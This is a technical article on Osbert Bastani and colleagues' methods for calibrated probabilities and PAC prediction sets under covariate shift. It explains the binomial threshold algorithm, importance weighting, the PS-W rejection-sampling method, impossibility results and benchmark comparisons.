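# Osbert Bastani's work on calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift

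## Prediction sets, their guarantee, and how a change in the data breaks it

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how much to trust each of a model's predictions. Most of its methods calibrate their estimates on one set of labelled examples and assume that later data will resemble it. Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails, for example when a hospital installs a system trained on another hospital's patients, or when a car trained mostly by day drives at night. Osbert Bastani is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and, according to Bastani's homepage, leads its trustml@Penn research group. With the computer scientists Sangdon Park and Insup Lee, the statistician Edgar Dobriban and others, Bastani has developed methods for quantifying uncertainty that are meant to remain valid under distribution shift.

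Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, give two reasons for using prediction sets. A robot can avoid any region where the set includes an obstacle, and a clinical system can alert a doctor when the set includes a dangerous diagnosis, even if it is not the model's top prediction.

### What a prediction set promises

Prediction sets start from a score function f(x, y), which measures how plausible label y is for input x. In a classifier, the score is usually the probability that the network outputs for y. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Deep networks are often poorly calibrated. In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) attribute this to overfitting, because a network that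 fits its training data too closely becomes overconfident.

A prediction set replaces the single best guess with every label whose score reaches a threshold τ:

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ τ }

If a network scores a photograph 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for wolf and 0.05 for fox, a threshold τ of 0.2 yields the set {husky, wolf}. Lowering τ makes the sets larger and less likely to leave out the true label. To choose τ, the developer measures how often each threshold leaves out the true label on a calibration set of m labelled examples kept out of training. The scores therefore need not be reliable.

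The guarantee that Bastani's group aims for has two parameters. Write error(C) for the probability that C(x) misses the true label of a fresh example. The method must then satisfy

Pr[ error(C) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability runs over the random draw of the calibration set. The tolerated miss rate is ε, and δ is the tolerated chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the miss rate ends up higher. Learning theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". A set that always contains every label meets it trivially and is useless, so the aim is to meet it with sets as small as possible.

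Conformal prediction, the standard way of building prediction sets, has a weaker guarantee than PAC, called marginal coverage. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over both calibration sets and test examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this does not rule out an unusual batch of calibration data after which the sets miss nearly every future label. This matters to a hospital that calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of patients, because good calibration data at other hospitals doesn't help its own patients. Marginal coverage requires only that the examples be exchangeable (their order carries no information), whereas the PAC guarantee requires the stronger assumption that they are drawn independently from one distribution.

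### How the base algorithm sets the threshold

The algorithm that the later papers extend comes from the 2020 paper, which says "confidence set" for prediction set. It runs in three steps.

1. Find k, the largest number of misses for which F(k; m, ε) ≤ δ. Here F(k; m, ε) = Σ (m choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k, is the probability of at most k misses in m independent trials when each trial misses with probability ε.
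2. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set τ to the (k + 1)th lowest score. The k examples below it count as misses, and any higher threshold would add another.

(The 2021 paper prints the coefficient in the sum as "m choose k", a misprint for "m choose i".)

With m = 100 calibration examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm must allow fewer than 10 misses, because a threshold with a true miss rate somewhat above 10% would often produce 10 or fewer in a sample of 100. If the true rate is 10%, the probability of at most 4 misses is 2.4% and the probability of at most 5 is 5.8%. So k = 4, and τ is the fifth-lowest score. With 1,000 calibration examples, the algorithm allows 84 misses, or 8.4%, because the miss rate in a larger sample tends to be closer to the true rate.

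Conformal prediction at the same ε would allow 9 misses among the 100 examples. That is enough for marginal coverage, but if the scores have no ties, about 45% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds 10%. The PAC algorithm returns the same prediction sets that conformal prediction would at a nominal miss rate of about 5%.

The algorithm picks τ using the same data on which it counts misses, which complicates the proof. Park and colleagues handle this by considering a fixed threshold τ*, at which the true miss rate is exactly ε. If the algorithm picks a τ whose true miss rate is above ε, then τ is higher than τ*, so the sets at τ* are at least as large and also miss at most k calibration examples. But the number of misses at τ* follows the binomial distribution with rate ε, and step 1 chose k so that a count this low has probability at most δ. The argument assumes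 that exact ties between scores have probability zero; where ties do occur, using a slightly lower threshold fixes the problem.

The same rule can be stated using a Clopper-Pearson bound, and the later work builds on this version. A Clopper-Pearson bound is an exact upper confidence limit on an unknown probability, computed from a count in independent trials. At 95% confidence, the bound on the true miss rate is 8.9% for 4 misses in 100 trials and 10.2% for 5. In their covariate-shift paper, Park and colleagues show that raising τ as long as this bound stays at or below ε gives the same threshold as counting up to k.

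The guarantee also requires a minimum number of examples. Even a threshold with no misses (k = 0) qualifies only if (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ. For ε = 0.1, that takes 29 examples at δ = 0.05 and 110 at δ = 0.00001, so making δ 5,000 times smaller less than quadruples the minimum. Lowering the allowed miss rate has a larger effect. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the minimum is 1,146. With fewer examples than the minimum, the algorithm has to return every label.

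None of these statistical ideas was new in 2020. In 1941, Samuel Wilks worked out how large a sample must be for tolerance limits computed from it to enclose a given share of the population with a given confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the binomial condition for conformal prediction under the name of training-conditional validity and showed that it follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is equivalent to one of Vovk's. They contributed an explicit, efficient algorithm for deep networks and a link to calibration.

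They tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 20,000 calibration images, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. A general-purpose bound from learning theory was useless at these settings because its safety margin, about 3.5 percentage points, is larger than the entire 1% error allowance. The binomial rule met the target, and its sets missed 0.66% of test labels with AlexNet and 0.61% with GoogLeNet, both older networks. A simpler method, which adds labels in order of probability until they total 99%, did not reliably reach the target. Even with calibrated probabilities, it fell just short on ImageNet and produced much larger sets.

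Calibrating the network's probabilities before choosing τ made the sets smaller for AlexNet but larger for GoogLeNet. The quality of the scores therefore affects how informative the sets are, but the guarantee holds with or without calibration.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

All of this applies to test data from the source distribution, P, which also supplied the calibration set. The data the model receives in use come from the target distribution, Q. Park and colleagues assumed that P and Q were equal and left covariate shift, one of the two main ways they can differ, to future work.

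Under covariate shift, how often each input appears changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. For example, a car maker may train a model on day and night images and then run the car only at night. Dark images become more common, but a given dark image is as likely to show a cyclist as before.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer. Label shift generally rules out covariate shift, in which the probability of each label given the input stays the same. When flu spreads, a patient with a given cough is more likely to have flu, so that probability changes.

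Either change breaks the binomial argument at the same step. The number of misses on the calibration set is still binomial, but its rate is the miss rate under P. The bound on that rate is still correct, but it does not bound the miss rate under Q. Collecting more source data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the miss rate under P more precise.

The two miss rates can differ greatly because the guarantee is an average over examples. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs on 10% of men and on no women. If it were used only on men, it would err twice as often as stated.

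Suppose that nine-tenths of the source images show daytime, and that the prediction sets miss the correct label for 4% of day images and 40% of night images. The overall miss rate is 7.6%, which is within ε = 0.1. For a fleet that does half its driving at night, the same sets miss 22%. If the shift is towards easy inputs, the guarantee still holds but the sets are larger than they need to be. On day images alone, for example, the miss rate is only 4%. Real shifts can be as severe as the invented shift to night driving. In one experiment by Park and colleagues, uncorrected sets with ε = 0.1 missed 36% of the labels on shifted images.

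A guarantee that held separately at every input would still hold under any covariate shift, because covariate shift changes only how often each input appears. But Vovk proved that if a method has this guarantee for every possible distribution, it must include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. With 1,000 labels and ε = 0.1, the prediction set at such an input would contain at least 900 labels on average.

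The way out that Bastani's group takes is to correct for the particular shift at hand, using importance weights. The importance weight of an example is how many times more likely it is under the target distribution than under the source. Under covariate shift it depends only on the input, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. Under label shift it depends only on the label, w(y) = q(y)/p(y). In both cases

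error under Q = average over P of [ w × (1 if the set misses the true label, 0 otherwise) ]

For the new fleet, night images have weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and day images have weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Day misses contribute 3.6 percentage points to the source error and night misses contribute 4. Multiplied by their weights, these become 2 and 20, which add up to the 22%. The calculation uses no labelled images from the new fleet.

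That last property makes the weights useful because Bastani's papers on covariate and label shift assume that labelled data come only from the source and that target inputs are unlabelled. The car maker can record as many night images as it wants but has to pay people to label them. If the developer had a few hundred labelled target images, it could rerun the base algorithm on them. Without them, the accuracy of the correction depends on the weights, and in practice nobody knows the true weights. Under covariate shift, the developer can estimate them from unlabelled inputs, usually with a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs.

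## Calibrated probabilities under covariate shift

Bastani's group first used such a classifier, called a source-discriminator, to correct a model's confidence. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) aims for calibrated probabilities on the target distribution. It assumes covariate shift and an upper bound U on the importance weights.

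### How the discriminator gives the weight

Mix source and target inputs in equal numbers, and let g(x) be the probability that input x came from the source. By Bayes' theorem, g(x) = 1/(1 + w(x)), and therefore

w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1

A night image with weight 5, as in the driving example, has a one-in-six chance of being a source image. The developer has only a trained discriminator ĝ that approximates g, and estimates the weight as ŵ = 1/ĝ − 1. When ĝ is small, small errors in it can cause large errors in ŵ. An output of 0.02 gives a weight of 49, and an output of 0.01 gives 99.

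### The bound

The network outputs a list of probabilities f(x), and y is the list with 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. The squared error ‖f(x) − y‖² is large when the network is confident and wrong. Its average is at least the squared calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from how often each label occurs. Park and colleagues therefore bound the average squared error on the target distribution, in four steps.

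1. As with the miss rate, the target error equals the weighted source error: E_Q[‖f − y‖²] = E_P[w ‖f − y‖²].
2. Replacing w with the estimate ŵ leaves a remainder, E_P[(w − ŵ) ‖f − y‖²].
3. Two standard inequalities bound the remainder by ½ E_P[‖f − y‖²] + ½ E_P[(w − ŵ)²].
4. The difference w − ŵ equals (ĝ − g)/(gĝ). Since no weight exceeds U, g is at least 1/(1 + U), and the theorem requires the same of ĝ. Dividing by both can therefore magnify the discriminator's error by up to (1 + U)², and squaring makes that (1 + U)⁴.

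Together these give

squared calibration error on the target ≤ E_P[ (1/ĝ − ½) ‖f − y‖² ] + (1 + U)⁴ E_R[ (ĝ − g)² ]

where R is the equal mixture of source and target inputs. The weighted-error term is an average over the source distribution, so the developer can estimate it from the labelled data. (Step 3 assumes that the squared error is at most 1. That holds for a single stated confidence, which is what the experiments measure. For a full list of probabilities it can reach 2, and the weight in the bound should then be 1/ĝ.)

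The factor (1 + U)⁴ removes most of the bound's practical value. For U = 10 it is 14,641. Because the squared calibration error for a single confidence cannot exceed 1, the bound is then informative only if the discriminator's probabilities are typically within about 0.8 percentage points of the ideal ones. For U = 5, the largest weight in the driving example, they must be within 2.8 points. Nobody knows U or the ideal discriminator in practice, so a developer cannot compute the bound and report it to a user. The weighted-error term is also loose. A forecaster that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is 0.21.

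What the theorem does provide is a training objective: make the discriminator accurate, then make the weighted error small.

### The algorithm

The correction is a version of temperature scaling, a standard method that multiplies all of a network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have raw scores of 4 and 0, the network is 98% confident in the first, and halving the scores reduces this to 88%. The ranking of the labels doesn't change. A small calibration set is usually enough because the method fits only one number.

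The full method has four steps.

1. Take the features computed by the network's second-to-last layer and train a further layer on top of them. The training rewards features that predict the source labels well but leave a discriminator unable to tell source from target.
2. Freeze these features, train a new source-discriminator on them, and calibrate it with a temperature of its own. An overconfident discriminator would produce extreme weights.
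3. Use the discriminator's output to weight each labelled source example held out for calibration.
4. Fit the temperature of the label predictor by minimising the weighted squared error on those examples.

Only the weighting in steps 3 and 4 follows from the theorem, and even there Park and colleagues simplify by training the discriminator and the temperature separately. They call the feature matching in step 1 a heuristic. It is meant to keep the weights bounded, because a target image unlike anything in the source may still have features similar to those of source images. They retrain the discriminator because that gave better weights in their experiments. Since they have no target labels to check against, they use rules of thumb to decide when to stop the feature training, such as a threshold on the discriminator's loss.

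Matching and weighting are also partial substitutes. If step 1 succeeded completely, the discriminator would output one half for every input, so every estimated weight would be 1 and the result would be ordinary temperature scaling on the new features.

### Why matched features may not be enough

Matching the features does not ensure that labels depend on them in the same way in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of that range, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. Assigning label 1 to inputs between −½ and 3/2 classifies both domains perfectly.

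Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can separate them. But the upper half has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1. Calibration also fails, because temperature scaling would push the confidence of a classifier that is perfect on the source towards 100%, and that classifier would be wrong on every target input.

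Zhao and colleagues also prove that when label frequencies differ between the domains, matching the features limits how accurate a classifier can be on both. No one can tell from unlabelled data whether a given application has this problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

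### The experiments of 2020

Park and colleagues tested small networks on shifts between MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They also used Office-31, which contains images of office objects from Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam. They sorted the test predictions into 15 bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of predictions in it. The table gives this calibration error for five of the shifts, in percent, with the standard deviation over 10 runs where it exceeds 0.01.

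| Source → target | Labels wrong on target | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighting alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47.44 | 42.43 | 36.89 | 7.68 ± 1.80 | 10.58 ± 4.67 |
| MNIST → USPS | 22.52 | 21.26 | 12.16 | 15.92 ± 1.38 | 10.85 ± 1.45 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34.14 | 33.94 | 28.63 | 26.08 ± 0.46 | 21.59 ± 5.40 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70.41 | 59.96 | 10.28 | 25.47 ± 8.98 | 8.57 ± 5.60 |
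| DSLR → Amazon | 70.05 | 35.09 | 66.21 | 65.89 | 21.25 ± 2.84 |

The full method has the lowest average error in four of the five rows, and it beats ordinary temperature scaling in all of them. With no shift (MNIST to MNIST), its error is only slightly higher, at 0.21% against 0.18%.

Ordinary temperature scaling can go badly wrong, as the DSLR row shows. The temperature was fitted on 74 held-out DSLR images and made the network more confident. On the Amazon images, the network was then about 96% confident on average but right 30% of the time. Almost all of the improvement came from the heuristic step of matching the features, not from weighting. Matching alone brought the error down to 21.39%.

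For USPS to MNIST, the improvement came from the weights, and adding feature matching made the result worse. For MNIST to SVHN, weighting alone did much worse than plain temperature scaling. Without target labels, a developer cannot reliably tell in advance which case applies.

The MNIST to SVHN result is also uncertain. The full method beats temperature scaling by 1.7 points, which is about the standard error of a 10-run average with this much spread. Every run used the same data, so the spread comes from randomness in training. Park and colleagues attribute it to the discriminator, which gave the same images very different weights in different runs. Few MNIST digits resemble photographed house numbers, so the temperature depends on the weights of those few. For MNIST to USPS the weights varied even more, but many source images were relevant and the errors largely averaged out.

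### Calibration without target labels since then

Pampari and Ermon (2020) proposed a similar correction in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, also using weights from a discriminator trained on matched features. They relate the instability to the known result that the weighted estimate can vary more as the two distributions get further apart. The weights can become infinite if some target inputs never occur in the source.

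Later researchers looked for ways to avoid the weights. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses only target images and the network's own predictions. It blends pairs of target images 65 to 35 and labels each blend with the network's prediction for the dominant image. A blend counts as an error if the network's prediction for it differs from that label. Hu and colleagues argue that blending more easily changes the predictions for images near a decision boundary, which are also misclassified more often, so a temperature fitted to the blends should suit the real target images.

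They also tested Park and colleagues' 2020 method on networks already adapted to the target. The method raised the average calibration error from 11.28% to 15.43% on Office-31 but lowered it from 16.15% to 13.84% on VisDA, a larger image benchmark. For one of the adapted networks on Office-31, the calibration error was 3.37% with PseudoCal, 12.63% with the 2020 method, and 2.42% with a temperature fitted using the true target labels.

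Another approach is to estimate the network's accuracy on the target domain and choose the temperature accordingly, as in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024). One way to estimate accuracy is to find the confidence threshold below which the share of source examples equals the source error rate, then use the share of target examples below that threshold as the estimated target error rate. This works only if confidence relates to error in the same way in both domains. Penso's thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which includes the 2024 paper's algorithm, reports that existing label-free methods often fail, particularly when the domains are very different.

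The digit benchmarks still show a large gap in 2026. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that confidence means the same in both domains, even when their input distributions differ, as long as inputs given the same confidence have the same average true label probabilities in each domain. The method trains networks towards this condition. It estimates the true probabilities with an extra output layer trained on source labels, and these estimates may be wrong on unfamiliar target images.

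With MNIST and USPS merged as the source and SVHN as the target, their method reduced the calibration error of LeNet-5, a small network, from 61.9% to 21.5%. PseudoCal reached 52.4%, and TransCal, a later importance-weighting method, did no better than no correction, at 63.7%. Training with target labels gave 1.03%. (The merged source makes these figures not comparable with the 2020 table.)

Other methods need no target data when they are fitted. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem that the calibration of a predictor calibrated against a family of functions of the input carries over to a new target if the target's importance weights lie close to that family. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners. They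 found that recent methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. Combining several networks and starting from large pretrained models both helped, though better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on source data. They did not test importance weighting.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration on the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data without an assumption that restricts the target labels. Two targets can have identical inputs but different labels, and any procedure using only these data will produce the same probabilities for both. For any such procedure, there is a pair of these targets where its calibration error is at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

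A few target labels can help more than an elaborate correction. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade other models' answers. Fitting a temperature to 16 labelled target examples gave a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling, a similar correction with two parameters, fitted to source labels. For applications with no target labels, Park and colleagues moved from improving probability estimates to constructing prediction sets with guarantees.

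## PAC prediction sets under covariate shift

PS-W, Park and colleagues' algorithm for covariate shift, randomly discards some labelled source examples so that the rest follow the target distribution, then runs the base algorithm on the remaining examples. It uses importance weights to decide which examples to discard, and most of the difficulty is in estimating those weights.

### Rejection sampling with known weights

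Suppose first that the developer knows every weight, as well as the largest one, b. For each source example, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the example if the number is at most w/b. This is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The algorithm keeps an input with source density p(x) with probability q(x)/(b·p(x)), so the inputs it keeps follow the target density q(x). Their labels also follow the target distribution, because under covariate shift a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains. On average, the algorithm keeps m/b examples.

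The examples that survive rejection sampling are independent draws from the target distribution, however many there are. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore applies to them as it does to source data without a shift, and the PAC guarantee holds exactly. The only change is that δ now also covers the randomness of the rejection sampling.

A fleet that does half its driving at night might have 1,000 calibration images, 800 taken by day and 200 by night. Day images then have weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night images 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With b = 2.5, the algorithm keeps every night image and a quarter of the day images, about 400 in all. If the sets at some threshold miss the label of 20 day images and 10 night images, the algorithm keeps about 5 of the day misses and all 10 night misses, so the miss rate is 15 in 400, or 3.75%. The Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence is 5.7%, which is below ε = 0.1,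 so the threshold passes and the algorithm can try a higher one.

Park and colleagues compare this with a cruder correction, PS-C, which skips the sampling. Since no weight exceeds b, the target miss rate is at most b times the source miss rate, so the developer can run the base algorithm with ε replaced by ε/b. In the example, 30 misses in 1,000 give a bound of 4.05% on the source miss rate. Multiplying by b = 2.5 gives a bound of 10.1% on the target miss rate, so PS-C rejects a threshold that rejection sampling accepts comfortably.

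The algorithm has to draw its random numbers once, before it searches for τ. If it drew new numbers at every step, the same threshold could pass once and fail the next time, as Bastani explains in his slides for the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024).

### The worst case within an interval

In practice, the developer has at best an interval for each weight. PS-W finds the weights within these intervals that maximize the Clopper-Pearson bound, and accepts a threshold only if that maximum is at most ε.

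Once the random numbers are fixed, these weights are easy to find, because raising an example's weight can only move it from discarded to kept. Keeping an example cannot lower the bound if the prediction set misses its label, and cannot raise the bound if the set contains the label. The worst case therefore gives every miss the upper end of its weight interval and every other example the lower end.

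In the driving example, suppose the intervals are 0.5 to 0.75 for day images and 2.2 to 2.8 for night images, with b = 2.8. The algorithm keeps 27% of the missed day images and 18% of the other day images. It keeps all of the missed night images and 79% of the others. This leaves about 304 images, of which about 15 are misses, so the miss rate rises to about 5.1% and the bound to about 7.5%.

This is more pessimistic than any real shift could be. All day images in the example have the same true weight, but the algorithm uses 0.75 for some and 0.5 for others. True weights also average exactly 1 over the source distribution, while the algorithm's weights average 0.85. Park and colleagues considered constraining the sum of the weights but decided against it because it would make the worst case hard to compute.

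PS-W uses half of δ for the chance that some true weight lies outside its interval, and the other half for the chance that the Clopper-Pearson bound fails.

The proof has a small gap. It treats b as a fixed number, but PS-W sets b to the largest upper end, which depends on the calibration inputs. Park and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds but do not prove this step separately. Computing b from a separate set of inputs would avoid the problem.

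### Where the intervals come from

PS-W estimates the intervals from unlabelled inputs. It divides the inputs into K bins and counts how many source and target examples fall into each. These counts are binomial, so Clopper-Pearson limits enclose the true share of each distribution in each bin. For every input in a bin, the weight then lies between

lower end = (target lower limit − E) / (source upper limit + E)

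upper end = (target upper limit + E) / (source lower limit − E)

The constant E accounts for variation in the densities within a bin. The theorem assumes that, for every input in a bin, the difference between the density at that input and the density elsewhere in the bin is at most E when integrated over the bin. If a bin holds 9% to 11% of the source distribution and 24% to 26% of the target distribution, the weight lies between 2.18 and 2.89 with E = 0, and between 2.15 and 2.93 with E = 0.001.

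If the densities are smooth, small enough bins satisfy this assumption, but the number of bins needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Park and colleagues use 2,048 features from the network. Even splitting each feature's range in half would create about 10⁶¹⁶ bins, nearly all of them empty.

They therefore group inputs into 10 bins of equal size by the output of a source-discriminator. Inputs in the same bin have similar estimated weights, but they may be far apart in feature space and their true weights may differ. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of source images with true weights 1 and 3. With more data, the interval narrows around the average, 2. If the sets miss labels only on the images with weight 3, PS-W counts those misses at about two-thirds of their true weight, and the target miss rate can exceed ε.

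Nor is there a way to measure E, which would require estimating densities in 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues chose 0.001 and found that even E = 0 kept the miss rate within the limit in their experiments. Bastani's University of Pennsylvania lecture is candid about how to obtain the intervals under covariate shift: "Need to use heuristics". (Under label shift, the same slide says, exact intervals are available.)

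### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even with a better way of choosing bins, the method would still need an assumption. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) consider methods that use labelled source data and unlabelled target data to meet the PAC guarantee for every possible covariate shift. They prove that under any such method, almost every possible outcome, right or wrong, has a probability of at least 1 − (ε + δ) of being in the prediction set. With the ε and δ from Park and colleagues' experiments, this bound is just under 90%. The proof covers continuous inputs and outcomes, and Qiu and colleagues note that a similar result holds for discrete labels. If the bound were the same for 345 classes, the sets would contain about 310 labels on average.

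The proof uses a theorem by Shah and Peters about testing conditional independence. Under covariate shift, the label is independent of the domain (source or target) given the input. When inputs are continuous, no finite sample can reliably distinguish this from a case where the label also depends on the domain. A method that works under every covariate shift must therefore almost work when the target labels are arbitrary, which requires prediction sets that include nearly all labels.

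The smoothness assumption avoids this result by excluding the distributions that produce it. The resulting finite-sample guarantee depends on an unverified E. Qiu and colleagues observe that knowing the weights or bounding their smoothness may not always be practical, so they relax the guarantee instead. Their method, PredSet-1Step, reaches confidence 1 − δ only in the limit of infinite data.

PredSet-1Step estimates two functions of the input: the importance weight and the probability that the prediction set misses the label. A correction term combines them so that the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, and a good estimate of one compensates for a poor estimate of the other. The method then picks the threshold using an approximate confidence bound based on the normal distribution, so the actual confidence can fall short of the target. Even if the errors of both estimates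 shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, the theorem's bound on this shortfall shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues applied the method to HIV risk in a South African cohort, with urban and rural communities as the source and peri-urban ones as the target.

### The tests on DomainNet and ImageNet

Park and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and averaged results over 100 trials. DomainNet contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and infographics. The source mixed all six styles, with 50,000 calibration images. One target was the same mixture, and each of the other six was a single style. ImageNet had 20,000 calibration images, and its targets were images with 13 kinds of synthetic corruption (ImageNet-C13) and images with small changes designed to fool the network (ImageNet-PGD).

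Corrupted images are rare in the source distribution, so the ImageNet tests rely on feature matching to keep the importance weights bounded. Feature matching carries the same risks here as in the 2020 method.

The table gives the miss rate and the average number of labels per set for six of the nine targets. Weighted conformal prediction, from Tibshirani and colleagues' *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), aims only for marginal coverage. PS-R uses rejection sampling and treats the discriminator's weights as exact, and PS-M uses a single estimated weight per bin instead of an interval.

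| Target | No correction | Weighted conformal | PS-R | PS-M | PS-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 9.7%, 28.2 | 10.5%, 26.1 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Quickdraw | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 8.8%, 4.3 | 8.7%, 4.2 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Clipart | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 8.0%, 19.4 | 8.6%, 14.8 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infograph | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 8.5%, 202.6 | 10.7%, 177.4 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
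| ImageNet-PGD | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 7.4%, 7.8 | 4.9%, 13.9 |
| ImageNet-C13 | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 9.5%, 15.9 | 6.1%, 35.8 |

PS-W stayed below 10% on all nine targets, but its sets were larger. In one DomainNet example, the uncorrected set for an image of a sea turtle was {brain}, and PS-W returned {fish, lion, lollipop, sea turtle}. On Infograph, where the network's top prediction was wrong 71% of the time, PS-W needed 216 of the 345 labels. Sets that large are valid but give the user little information. On ImageNet-PGD, the uncorrected sets already met the target, and the correction made them two and a half times as large.

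The comparison with PS-M supports using intervals, since a single estimate per bin pushed the miss rate slightly above 10% on Sketch, Painting and Infograph. The case against PS-R is less clear. Its sets were smaller than PS-W's on every DomainNet target, and its average miss rate was always below 10%. But an average of 9.7% leaves little room for variation between trials, and with δ = 0.00001 almost no trial should exceed 10%. On the two ImageNet targets, PS-R returned all 1,000 labels, which Park and colleagues attribute to the uncalibrated weights. A few extreme weights would be enough to raise b so far that almost no examples are kept.

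Across all nine targets, the sets contained an average of about 12% of the possible labels with PS-W, 32% with PS-R and 56% with PS-C. PS-R's average is higher than PS-W's because of the ImageNet failures.

Park and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true weights. PS-R met the guarantee when it used those weights. With estimated weights, its sets became far too large, so its miss rate fell close to zero. PS-W produced more useful sets and still met the target.

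### Weighting instead of discarding

Weighted conformal prediction keeps every calibration example. It sets the threshold so that the missed examples make up at most a fraction ε of the total weight, counting the new test input's weight as a miss. In the driving example, the 30 misses have a weight of 20 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5 = 37.5 out of a total of 1,000. This is the same 3.75% as before, but computed from all 1,000 images without random draws.

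With the true weights, this gives marginal coverage, so its miss rate could exceed 10% in about half of the trials, but its average miss rate should not. The table's averages of 11% or more therefore suggest that the estimated weights were wrong or that the shift was not a pure covariate shift.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) obtains a PAC guarantee from the same weighted threshold by computing it at a stricter level than ε. As in the proof for the base algorithm, it is enough to consider the fixed threshold whose target miss rate is exactly ε. If the chosen threshold misses too many target labels, the examples missed at the fixed threshold must carry unusually little weight, and a standard inequality limits how often this happens. An earlier bound in Pournaderi and Xiang's *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under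 Covariate Shift* (2024) contained an unknown constant, so nobody could use it to certify a particular set.

Pournaderi's main criticism of rejection sampling is that the largest weight determines how much data is discarded. Suppose a group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the two distributions otherwise differ little. Members of the group have weight 21, so rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the calibration set to correct for a change that affects 1% of target inputs. The extra strictness in Pournaderi's method depends mostly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted inputs. In this example, those are the top 5% of the target, and their average weight is 5.2.

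In simulations of this shift with ε = δ = 0.05 and 5,000 examples, Pournaderi's prediction intervals were 10% wider than those of weighted conformal prediction without a PAC guarantee, while rejection sampling's were 18% wider. Under a milder shift, with a largest weight of about 4 and 2,000 examples, Pournaderi's intervals were 13% wider and rejection sampling's were 10% wider. Rejection sampling benefits there from the exact binomial limit, which is tighter than a general inequality. Capping the largest weights, and accounting for the bias this introduces, can improve both methods. On four real datasets with artificial shifts, capped rejection sampling gave the narrowest valid intervals under the original, stronger shifts.

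Coverage also depends on the random draws in rejection sampling. Pournaderi reran rejection sampling 300 times on the same 5,000 examples from the rare-group shift, and coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%. The guarantee allows for this variation only if the developer runs the algorithm once. Rerunning it and keeping the smallest sets would invalidate the guarantee.

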